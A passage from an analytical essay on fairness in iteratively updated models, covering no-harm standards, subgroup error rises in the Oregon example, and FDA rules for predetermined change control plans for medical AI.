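Mittelstadt and colleagues propose levelling-up methods, which set a minimum level of performance for every group instead of requiring equal levels. An organiser could require each version of a live model to meet this minimum before release. This would prevent the most serious interim rises, but a group well above the minimum could still lose much of its accuracy.

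### Fairness without harm

A no-harm standard compares each group's result under one model with its result under another. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* frames this in terms of preference, where each group should prefer the model assigned to it, judging by accuracy alone. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) earlier trained separate models for different groups and used such preferences to choose which attributes to divide people by.

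The choice of baseline largely determines what the standard protects. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses as its baseline an ordinary model trained to minimise average error over everyone. On Ham10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, separate models for groups defined by gender or age failed to beat this baseline, so the no-harm rule left every group with the ordinary model. This was safe but brought no improvement, and a strict veto can cause the same problem in step-by-step correction.

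In Oregon, the updates in rounds 3 and 4 raised the group's error, so they fail a no-harm test against the version before each update, at least on the holdout set. The result against the starting model is unknown, but that test would be weak because the starting model is a tree with a single split, which almost any reasonable model should beat. A better baseline would be a depth-10 tree trained on all Oregonians, which an organisation could have used without group-by-group correction. Globus-Harris and colleagues don't report how accurate such a tree would have been for Native people.

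A model can also pass a no-harm test before release and still cause harm afterwards. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* warns that its method for choosing models may not work as intended if the population changes substantially. The organiser would have to repeat the test on recent data while the model is in use.

### US rules for updating medical AI

Medical devices show how a regulator handles a model that changes after release. A US law passed in December 2022 allows a manufacturer to submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop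 and test them, and what effects they could have.

The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable. An authorised plan has more force. In the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA warns that departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order.

That edition recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The second comparison would reveal an interim rise that the first could miss. Manufacturers should set the criteria for success in advance and should not release a change that fails them. They should also consider how changes affect one another and their combined effect.

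The FDA also suggests that manufacturers explain, among other things, which high-risk subgroups they will evaluate, how they will detect changes in performance for particular groups of patients, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. It also suggests they explain whether they will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and tell patients about important differences. This could help people who received a wrong result from an interim version, who would not benefit from a correction that applies only to future patients.

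The guidance doesn't forbid every drop in performance for a subgroup. The manufacturer proposes the subgroups and the criteria, and the FDA reviews them. In one simplified example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The new version must keep its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, within a set margin of the original's. The example includes no separate margin for any group of patients, so a real plan would have to add one to detect a loss like the one in Oregon.

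Such a margin would be hard to enforce for a small group. Suppose a plan for the Oregon model allowed the Native group's error to rise by at most 5 points and required statistical evidence that the rise was within that limit. Among 110 people, an update makes 8 correct predictions wrong and 8 wrong predictions correct. The measured error doesn't change, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 7, so the update fails because a rise of more than 5 points can't be ruled out. If predictions changed at the same rate in a larger sample, the test would need about 460 people to give a harmless update an 80 percent chance of passing. The whole Oregon dataset contains only 552 or 372 Native people, depending on which headings are right.

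An open bias bounty would also be hard to fit into such a plan. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, but a bounty accepts any group and any model from anyone. A manufacturer could still use a bounty to find problems, then test the proposed corrections privately and apply for permission to release those that its plan doesn't cover.
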